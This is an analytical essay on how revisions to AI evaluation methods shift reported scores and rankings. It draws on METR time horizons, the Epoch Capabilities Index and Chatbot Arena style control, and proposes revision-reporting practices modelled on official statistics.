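Changing only the software also changed the gaps between models but not their order. On identical tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 1.3 times as long as o3's under Vivaria and 2.1 times as long under Inspect. The ratio of Opus 4.5's horizon to Sonnet 4.5's fell from 2.4 under Vivaria to 1.6 under Inspect.

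Comparing a Vivaria score with an Inspect score can reverse the ranking of two models. Under Vivaria, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 138 minutes and Sonnet 4.5 had 122. Sonnet 4.5's horizon under Inspect was 164 minutes, longer than GPT-5's under Vivaria. But METR published no Inspect result for GPT-5 on those tasks, so the reversal may come entirely from the difference in software.

The March 2026 correction to the curve fit had less effect on comparisons between recent models, because when two models' horizons both fall, most of the change cancels in the ratio between them. Even if one model's horizon had fallen by the maximum of 20% and another's had stayed the same, the ratio would have changed by at most a quarter.

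The choice of tasks again made more difference. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was about twice as long as GPT-5.2's on the full suite. When METR left out the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, while most models' horizons changed by no more than 5–10%. If GPT-5.2 was one of those, Opus 4.6 still led on the private tasks, but its horizon was only 1.1 to 1.3 times as long, so the twofold gap depended on a handful of public problems.

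### Overlapping intervals and paired comparisons

METR gives Opus 4.5's time horizon a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes and GPT-5's one of 117 to 480. The intervals overlap over much of their range, but this doesn't establish that the models are tied. The intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, and a set with many easy long tasks would raise both horizons while barely changing the ratio between them. METR resamples the tasks separately for each model, so readers can't tell from the published intervals how far two horizons would move together.

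A paired comparison looks at how two models differ on the same tasks. Suppose model A passes 60 of 100 tasks and model B passes 50. Taken separately, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the intervals run from 50 to 70 and from 40 to 60. Whether A's lead is convincing depends on which tasks each model passed:

| | Both pass | Only A passes | Only B passes | Neither passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
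| The models mostly pass the same tasks | 48 | 12 | 2 | 38 |
| Their results are unrelated | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

Tasks on which both models get the same result don't help us tell which is better. If the models mostly pass the same tasks, they differ on only 14, and A wins those 12 to 2. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 1% of the time. If their results are unrelated, they differ on 50 tasks and A wins 30 to 20. Equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 20% of the time. Neither interval changes between the two cases.

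Time horizons work the same way on a logarithmic scale. If the two estimates have standard errors $s_A$ and $s_B$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of the difference between them is

$$s_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_A s_B}$$

On a natural log scale, the gap between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 is 0.40, and the published intervals imply standard errors of about 0.37 for Opus 4.5 and 0.36 for GPT-5. If the errors in the two estimates are uncorrelated, the standard error of the difference is 0.52, so the gap could easily be chance. It would be statistically significant at the 5% level if the correlation were above about 0.85.

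An analyst could use METR's public data to find out which is closer to the truth. For each bootstrap draw, the analyst would use the same tasks for both models, refit both curves and record the ratio of the horizons. The spread of those ratios gives an interval for the lead itself. METR did something similar in January when it used paired t-tests to compare Vivaria with Inspect, although those tests compared success rates, not horizons.

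A paired comparison requires two models that were run on the same tasks. It also doesn't show whether they would rank in the same order on a different kind of task, so a statistically significant lead on one suite can disappear on another.

### Who held the record

In June 2026, ProPakistani reported Epoch AI's announcement that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. It was Anthropic's first lead on the index in over a year. GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead again, by 161.3 to 161.0, in the table Epoch AI published around July. Fable 5 was back in first place, by 162.5 to 161.7, in Epoch AI's September table.

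The record holder at the end of 2025 also depends on which table is used. In Epoch AI's earlier table, which covers models up to December 2025, Google held the record, with 154.0 points for Gemini 3 Pro against 152.0 for GPT-5.2. In both 2026 tables, GPT-5.2 leads Gemini 3 Pro by about 0.3 points, and GPT-5.2 Pro, listed separately, has a larger lead. In those tables, OpenAI therefore holds the record from 11 December.

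From July to September, the scores of most leading models changed by 0.7 points or less. A change of that size doesn't threaten an order if both models move together:

| Comparison | Lead in July | Lead in September |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 over GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex over Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 over GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro over Claude Fable 5 | 0.3 | −0.8 |

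GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 both gained about a third of a point, so they stayed in the same order even though only 0.4 points separated them. Opus 4.6 had led GPT-5.2 Pro by twice that, but it lost 0.6 points while GPT-5.2 Pro gained 0.3, which reversed their order. Fable 5 gained 1.5 points, far more than the others, perhaps because it was the newest of these models and Epoch was still collecting its results.

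Changing the distance between the index's two anchor models can't alter the models' order, because it multiplies every gap between scores by the same factor.

Epoch writes that the scores rarely change enough to shuffle the rankings significantly. The two 2026 tables support this for models whose scores are well apart. Among 15 leading models that appear in both tables, from Claude Fable 5 down to Gemini 3 Pro, nine of the 105 pairs reversed order between July and September. Eight of the 25 pairs that had been within one point of each other in July reversed, compared with one of the 80 pairs that had been further apart.

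### Epoch's count of 17 leaders

Epoch's July analysis counts 17 models that have led the index since GPT-4, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. Epoch counts any increase in the top estimated score, however small, as a change of leader, and it uses current scores, not the scores models had at release. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reported this as 17 changes of leader.

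The September table also contains 17 successive leaders after GPT-4, but they can't all be the same models as in July. Fable 5 is on the September list but was behind GPT-5.5 Pro in July, so at least one July leader must have dropped out. Opus 4.6 is a plausible candidate because it fell below GPT-5.2 Pro between the two tables. It came out on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored higher, so it could have led only nominally. Epoch may also have treated same-day releases differently in the two analyses.

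In the September table, 13 of the 17 new leaders beat the previous one by more than a point. The other four are easier to doubt:

| New leader | Previous leader | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | 0.32 |
| o3-pro | o3 | 0.45 |
| Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.77 |

Without those four, the count falls to 13. It could also rise, because three other models came within 0.7 points of the record when they were released. The first GPT-4 Turbo was 0.2 points behind GPT-4, Grok 4 was 0.6 behind o3-pro, and GPT-5.1 was 0.7 behind GPT-5 Pro.

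The median lead is much more stable than the count. The median completed lead is 48 days with all 17 leaders and the September table's release dates, and 53 days without the four doubtful leaders.

GPT-4's roughly year-long lead is also robust. Epoch puts it at 352 days. It would have lasted 317 days if the first GPT-4 Turbo had overtaken GPT-4, and 392 days if Claude 3 Opus had not. No later model's lead comes close to any of these figures.

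Epoch's smaller claim in the same analysis, that no model since GPT-4 has led for 100 days or more, depends on a release date. Epoch counts 98 days for o1, up to 25 March 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook it. The September table lists Gemini 2.5 Pro's release date as 31 March, which would give o1 104 days.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

A much larger reshuffle happened in August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and predicts each vote from the difference between the two models' strengths. Many users wondered why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group that ran the site, tested whether voters were rewarding long and heavily formatted answers.

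LMSYS kept the votes and added four measures of style to the formula:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\big)$$

Here *β* is a model's strength, each *z* is a difference in style between the two answers, and each *γ* is the effect of that difference on votes. LMSYS measures style by an answer's length and the number of headers, bold passages and lists it contains. It divides each difference by the two answers' total for that measure, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. It then normalizes the result.

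Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each kind of formatting. One unit of the normalized length difference therefore raises an even chance of winning to about 56%. Many ranks changed as a result:

| Model | All prompts, before and after | Hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 → 2 | 2 → 3 |
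| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Of the 20 models in LMSYS's overall table, ten moved by at least three places and five stayed where they were, including the top model. GPT-4o mini went from ten places above Claude 3 Opus to one place below it. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its rank across all prompts did not change.

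The old ranking measured which answers people preferred, and the new one estimates which they would prefer if the style were the same, so the reshuffle doesn't mean that the old ranking was wrong. LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational. A model that explains its reasoning may write longer answers that are better, and controlling for length could then take away credit it deserves.

The site, now called Arena, still publishes a style-controlled text ranking. In 2026 andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that the ranking's public copy lacked a Gemini model in the website's top ten, and a staff member updated the copy by hand. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, had by then extended style control to emojis and emotional tone.

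Arena has since used the same technique for other biases. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests between two models. Voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if another model from the same company, or the model itself, had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its formula. It also planned to add older votes of this kind gradually, so a model's score could shift slightly without any new votes.

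Changing what a score measures can reverse a ranking. Until September 2026, the steerability score in Arena's newer ranking of AI agents measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Suppose that in 100 turns each, one model makes 20 mistakes and fixes 16, while another makes four and fixes two. The first model scores 80% and the second 50%, although the second needed far fewer corrections. Arena now evaluates every turn it can judge. If the score were the share of turns without a mistake, the first model would still get 80%, but the second would get 96%.

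## How revisions should be reported

When METR switched from TH1 to TH1.1, it published the old and new horizons side by side, explained why it had changed the tasks, and added the data for both suites to its public repository. Readers can choose either series on METR's chart and on the version that other websites can embed, which links to the code and raw data. Because the data are public, Nguyen and Fithian could refit every horizon without METR's help.

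METR reports revisions less carefully on its page of current figures. As of 2 September 2026, the page's update log gave the March correction to the curve fit one line, with no old values and no list of affected models. The log had no entry for the switch to TH1.1. This may be because the page went live a week after the switch, but the log goes back to March 2025. It lists GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as an addition in both November 2025 and February 2026, probably because METR scored it again on the new suite.

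On the same date, the page's FAQ still listed GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is its TH1 score. The chart's label for TH1.1 mentions only "a larger task suite", not the removed tasks, the rewritten tasks or the new infrastructure.

Other evaluators also keep some records and omit others:

| Series | Version label | Record of changes | Earlier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizons | TH1, TH1.1, TH2 | Detailed announcement for TH1.1; incomplete log | TH1 still on the chart; values from before the March correction not in the log |
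| FrontierMath (Epoch AI) | Versions 1 and 2 | Changelog and counts of errors | Separate page for version 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (Epoch AI) | Numbered versions | Changelog without the effect on scores | Left out of the default chart |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Dates on some tables | General warning that scores may shift | In tables attached to older analyses |
| ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize) | Dated changes | Changelog for the scoring rule and games | In news coverage from March 2026 |
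| Artificial Analysis index | Numbered versions | Version history since January 2024 | In dated announcements and on other websites |

Most of these organizations tell readers that something changed. Readers have more trouble finding out what a particular model's score was before the change.

### What happens to copied scores

Websites that copy a score may keep showing it after the evaluator revises it. In June 2026, three months after METR cut its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon to 12 hours, AI Directory still listed it as more than 14 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* handled the change better by giving about 12 hours and noting that METR first reported about 14.5, so readers who have seen both numbers know why they differ.

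In June, Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page that republishes METR's results, described the original 2025 setup, including about eight attempts per task, but did not name a suite version. The page also says that a model's score depends on the longest task it can complete, although its methodology section correctly describes the score as the 50% point on a fitted curve. Readers can't tell from the description which of METR's methods produced the horizons listed there.

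An evaluator can make it easier for other websites to update the scores they copy. If every score in the downloadable data had a version number and a date, a website could check automatically whether its copy was out of date.

### Freezing, recomputing or running both methods

An evaluator that changes its method has three main options for its published scores. It can freeze them and start a new series, recompute them all with the new method, or run both methods in parallel on some of the same models.

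Freezing a series of scores takes almost no effort and preserves what people knew at the time. If a company chose its safeguards in 2025 because of a particular score, a frozen series lets others check that decision. Freezing also suits an index like Artificial Analysis's, which changes its tests to measure different work. However, old and new models can't be compared across a change of method. Freezing is also a poor way to handle plain errors, such as a wrong answer key, because nobody benefits from keeping the incorrect scores.

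Recomputing old scores keeps all the models comparable. It works best when the evaluator can use stored results, as METR did in March 2026 and Epoch AI does whenever it refits its index. But it changes the historical record, so a score quoted accurately last year no longer matches the website. If the new method needs new attempts, the evaluator usually has to leave out withdrawn models, and the recomputed series then covers only some of the models in the old one.

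Of the three options, only parallel runs directly measure the effect of the new method. They also cost the most, because the evaluator has to keep two systems working and run some models twice. METR used parallel runs for part of its January revision, with three models, to separate the effect of the tasks from that of the infrastructure.

When an evaluator corrects an error in grading or statistics, it should recompute every score it can from stored attempts and archive the old values. When it adopts new tasks or a new scaffold, it should run both the old and new methods on a small set of models and leave the other models' scores unchanged under their old label.

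The models for the parallel runs should range from weak to strong, because a new suite may affect their scores differently. Including early models is especially important because the two versions of GPT-4 account for about three quarters of the change in growth rate among the seven models with both scores. Rerunning only the 2025 models would have understated that change. Repeating one complete evaluation with nothing changed would also help separate random variation from the effect of the method.

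### The cost of rerunning old models

METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate one model, so rerunning all 33 models with TH1 scores one after another would take at least 33 to 66 weeks. *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express describes METR as a 30-person nonprofit that receives free computing credits from the major AI companies, so staff time may limit it more than computing costs do.

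Private tasks also make retesting harder, because METR will run them only through a service that keeps no copy of the data. For open-weight models, METR must also find a host that runs the model correctly and reliably, so an old one can be hard to retest even though no company can withdraw it.

Evaluators can prepare for model withdrawals, as METR did with GPT-4 0314 and o1-preview. When a company announces that it will retire a model, evaluators who have drafted their next task suite can run the model on the new tasks before access ends. Evaluators should also store every attempt in full so they can regrade it years later.

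Evaluators can report revisions in detail while keeping the tasks' content private. For each task, they can publish an identifier, a human time and whether the task was unchanged, rewritten, retimed, added or removed. METR published totals for these groups. With a task-by-task list, outsiders could refit each horizon using only the unchanged tasks.

### Revision policies in official statistics

Government statisticians routinely revise their figures, and users expect them to. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes three estimates of each quarter's economic growth, about a month apart. It revises them again in annual updates, and more thoroughly about every five years. It announces the dates in advance, so users usually know when a revision is coming, though its size may still surprise them.

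The European Statistics Code of Practice, which covers Eurostat and the national statistical offices, calls for offices to announce major revisions and changes in method in advance, and to correct errors as soon as possible and tell the public. AI evaluators could also treat method changes and errors differently. METR was right to correct its curve fit without waiting for a scheduled date, but it could have announced a change of task suite weeks ahead.

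Advance notice matters more when people act on the scores. According to The Indian Express, Wall Street investors study METR's chart, and AI companies compete for higher time horizons. Announcing a release date would give everyone the new scores at the same time and make readers less likely to mistake a change of method for news about a model.

Economists also archive old versions of their data. Dean Croushore and Tom Stark built a data set of U.S. economic figures as they stood at many past dates, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now maintains. Researchers use it to test forecasting methods on the data forecasters had at the time. The OECD keeps a similar database of original releases.

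AI forecasts need the same kind of archive. Cotra based her January 2026 forecast on Claude Opus 4.5's TH1 score, which METR replaced two weeks later. Anyone judging the forecast has to decide whether a score from TH1.1 or TH2 should count. Forecasters can avoid the problem by naming the suite in advance.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics both freezes and recomputes its consumer price figures. When it improves its methods, it generally leaves the published values of the main Consumer Price Index unchanged, partly because many contracts and benefits depend on them. It also publishes a research series that recalculates inflation since 1978 with current methods. People can use the fixed series to settle a contract and the recalculated one to study long-term trends.

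Statistical offices also study the size of their past revisions. For the seven models with both scores in METR's January comparison, the average change on a logarithmic scale was a fall of 4%, because rises and falls nearly cancelled. The average size of the change, ignoring direction, was a factor of 1.4, or about two months of progress at METR's newer growth rate. Publishing this factor next to the confidence interval would help readers judge how much a score might change even if the model stays the same.

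Later estimates of a quarter's economic growth usually draw on more complete data about the same quarter, which is a reason to prefer them. A new task suite, however, may measure something slightly different from the old one. Nguyen and Fithian make this explicit by defining a time horizon for a particular distribution of tasks. An evaluator should therefore state whether a revision improves the estimate of the same quantity or changes the quantity being measured.

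### Linking suites through unchanged tasks

Educational test makers compare people who took different versions of an exam by including some of the same questions in both versions. Suppose last year's students and this year's students both averaged 70% on their own exams, but last year's averaged 60% on the shared questions and this year's averaged 66%. This year's students were probably stronger, and their exam was probably harder.

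METR's method may still need a link between task suites, even though human time gives every suite a common scale. METR's results from January suggest that tasks that took humans the same time were not quite equally hard for AI models in every suite.

The simplest way to convert old scores, multiplying them all by one factor, works badly here. Applying the average fall of 4% would change Grok 4's TH1 horizon from 109 minutes to 105. But the scores of o3 and GPT-5, which had been just below and above Grok 4's, rose by 29% and 55%. Applying those increases would give Grok 4 a horizon of 140 to 169 minutes.

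Linking individual tasks uses more of the data. In a basic version of Nguyen and Fithian's task-level model, the chance *p* that AI model *j* solves task *i* depends on the model's ability *α* and the task's difficulty *θ*:

$$\log\frac{p_{ji}}{1-p_{ji}} = \alpha_j-\beta\theta_i$$

Suppose model A is no longer available and has results only on the old suite, while model B has run on both. Task U is unchanged and task N is new. The formula implies that

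$$\text{odds}_{A,N} = \text{odds}_{A,U}\times\frac{\text{odds}_{B,N}}{\text{odds}_{B,U}}$$

If A solved U in 40% of its attempts, its odds of solving U were 2 to 3. If B solves U 80% of the time and N 60% of the time, B's odds fall from 4 to 1 on U to 1.5 to 1 on N. Multiplying A's odds by 1.5/4 gives 1 to 4, so A should solve N, the new task, about 20% of the time.

An evaluator would fit all the models and tasks together instead of using one pair at a time. The evaluator could then predict a withdrawn model's success rate on every new task, combine the predictions with the model's actual results on the unchanged tasks, and fit METR's usual curve to estimate its TH1.1 horizon. This estimate would need its own label and a wider interval because it would rely partly on predictions for tasks the model never attempted.

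The method fails if the shared tasks are too easy. Suppose B solves U in all six attempts. At the usual 5% level, that result is compatible with any true success rate above about 61%. The calculation then puts A's chance of solving N anywhere from nearly zero to 39%, a range too wide to be useful. Adding more tasks that B always solves can raise the lower limit on B's ability but can't provide an upper limit.

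Linking TH1.1 to TH2 through the strongest models is difficult because TH1.1 has few tasks long enough to measure them. METR called TH1.1 nearly saturated within weeks of its release. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview later reached a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and Metavert notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long.

Slightly older models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 would make a better link because they fail many of the long tasks in TH1.1, but they would also have to solve some of TH2's new tasks. If they failed them all, METR would need a stronger model to connect those tasks to the rest, and each extra step would add error. It is therefore better to introduce a new suite while the leading models still fail a good share of the old one.

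Saturation is one of several difficulties with shared tasks. They should resemble the whole suite, but up to 66 of the 102 tasks that TH1.1 kept unchanged may be single steps that take people seconds. The scaffold also has to stay the same, because o3's horizon on identical tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78 under the new infrastructure. If companies train on a public task, it becomes easier for later models, and the new tasks then look harder than they are. Even a good set of software tasks can't link a suite to open-ended tasks that require a different ability, such as judging philosophical arguments.

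### A revision notice for TH1.1

The notice below applies these ideas to METR's January 2026 revision. METR published most of the information, but spread it across an announcement, tables and footnotes. The rows on ranking and outdated claims are additions based on METR's figures.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Series and date | METR time horizons, TH1 to TH1.1, 29 January 2026 |
| Type of revision | New task suite and new infrastructure. The quantity measured has changed slightly. |
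| What changed | 73 tasks added, 15 removed and 53 updated; Vivaria replaced by Inspect |
| Why | Too few long tasks; some tasks had confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes |
| Old and new 50% horizons, in minutes | GPT-4 0314: 5.4 → 3.5<br>GPT-4 1106: 8.5 → 3.6<br>Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 56 → 60<br>Claude Opus 4: 86 → 101<br>o3: 94 → 121<br>GPT-5: 138 → 214<br>Claude Opus 4.5: 289 → 320 |
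| Effect of new tasks, on old infrastructure | GPT-4o −35%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0%, o3 +23% |
| Effect of new infrastructure, on new tasks | GPT-4o −17%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet +2%, o3 +3% |
| Effect of random variation | Not measured separately |
| Models not rerun | 19 of 33, because they were unavailable, needed a heavily altered scaffold or were far from the frontier at release. Their TH1 scores should not be compared with TH1.1 scores. |
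| Effect on doubling time | Since 2019: 196 days, unchanged, with TH1 scores for the three earliest models<br>Since 2023: 165 → 131 days<br>Since 2024: 109 → 89 days |
| Effect on ranking | No change among the seven models above |
| Claims that no longer hold | GPT-4 1106 was clearly ahead of GPT-4 0314.<br>Claude Opus 4.5 had twice GPT-5's horizon. |
| Where to find old scores | TH1 series on the chart; data for both suites in the public repository |

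The row on outdated claims takes the most work, because the evaluator has to reread what it and others concluded from the old scores. Journalists and policymakers can also use this row most quickly, because they can see from it whether a claim they have repeated is still supported. A change of some days in a growth rate may not matter to them.

A correction needs much less space. METR's March log entry could have read, "We corrected the curve fit, which lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 14 h 30 min to 11 h 59 min."

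### Citing a score

People who cite a time horizon should give the suite version, the success rate, the confidence interval and the publication date. A full citation might read, "In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 320 minutes on TH1.1, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes." People should also name the scaffold and the model's effort setting when they cite benchmarks where either makes a large difference, such as ARC-AGI-3. They should note when a score comes from another website's copy.

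Reporting a score's interval is not enough, because a revision can also change the rate of improvement that the scores imply. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* gives the wide interval around Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, but it then compares the model with GPT-5 on TH1 and calls the result a doubling in three months, the fastest sustained improvement METR had recorded. The two models' scores imply a doubling time of about 102 days on TH1, but 188 days on TH1.1, which is close to METR's long-run average.

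The same source extended the fast rate to predict a 10-hour horizon by spring 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, so the forecast was fairly accurate, even though the comparison behind it no longer held after the revision.

Growth rates calculated from two new models deserve particular caution. In *AGI Progress Journal*, akimakimov calculated a doubling time of 49 days from GPT-5.2's horizon of 394 minutes and Opus 4.6's of 870. With METR's corrected figures, Opus 4.6's horizon is about twice GPT-5.2's, which makes the doubling time 56 days. A bigger problem than the error is that the calculation treats both scores as exact, even though the interval around Opus 4.6's is very wide. Lee and Cotra both gave that interval when they cited the 12-hour estimate.

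A citation of a doubling time should also include the trend's start date. Newsroom America wrote in November 2026 that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months, but the original estimate was about seven. In June 2026, AI Directory had given seven months for METR's chart. METR has published both numbers, but for different periods and task suites.

Leaving out a trend's start date can also make a revision look like faster progress. After the January update, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* announced that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, and called this the update's most relevant news. It compared the new rate with METR's old seven-month doubling time, or a little over threefold growth a year. But TH1 had already shown tenfold growth for models released since 2024. For that same period, the new suite raised the estimate from 10-fold to 17-fold, and neither figure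 has a confidence interval.
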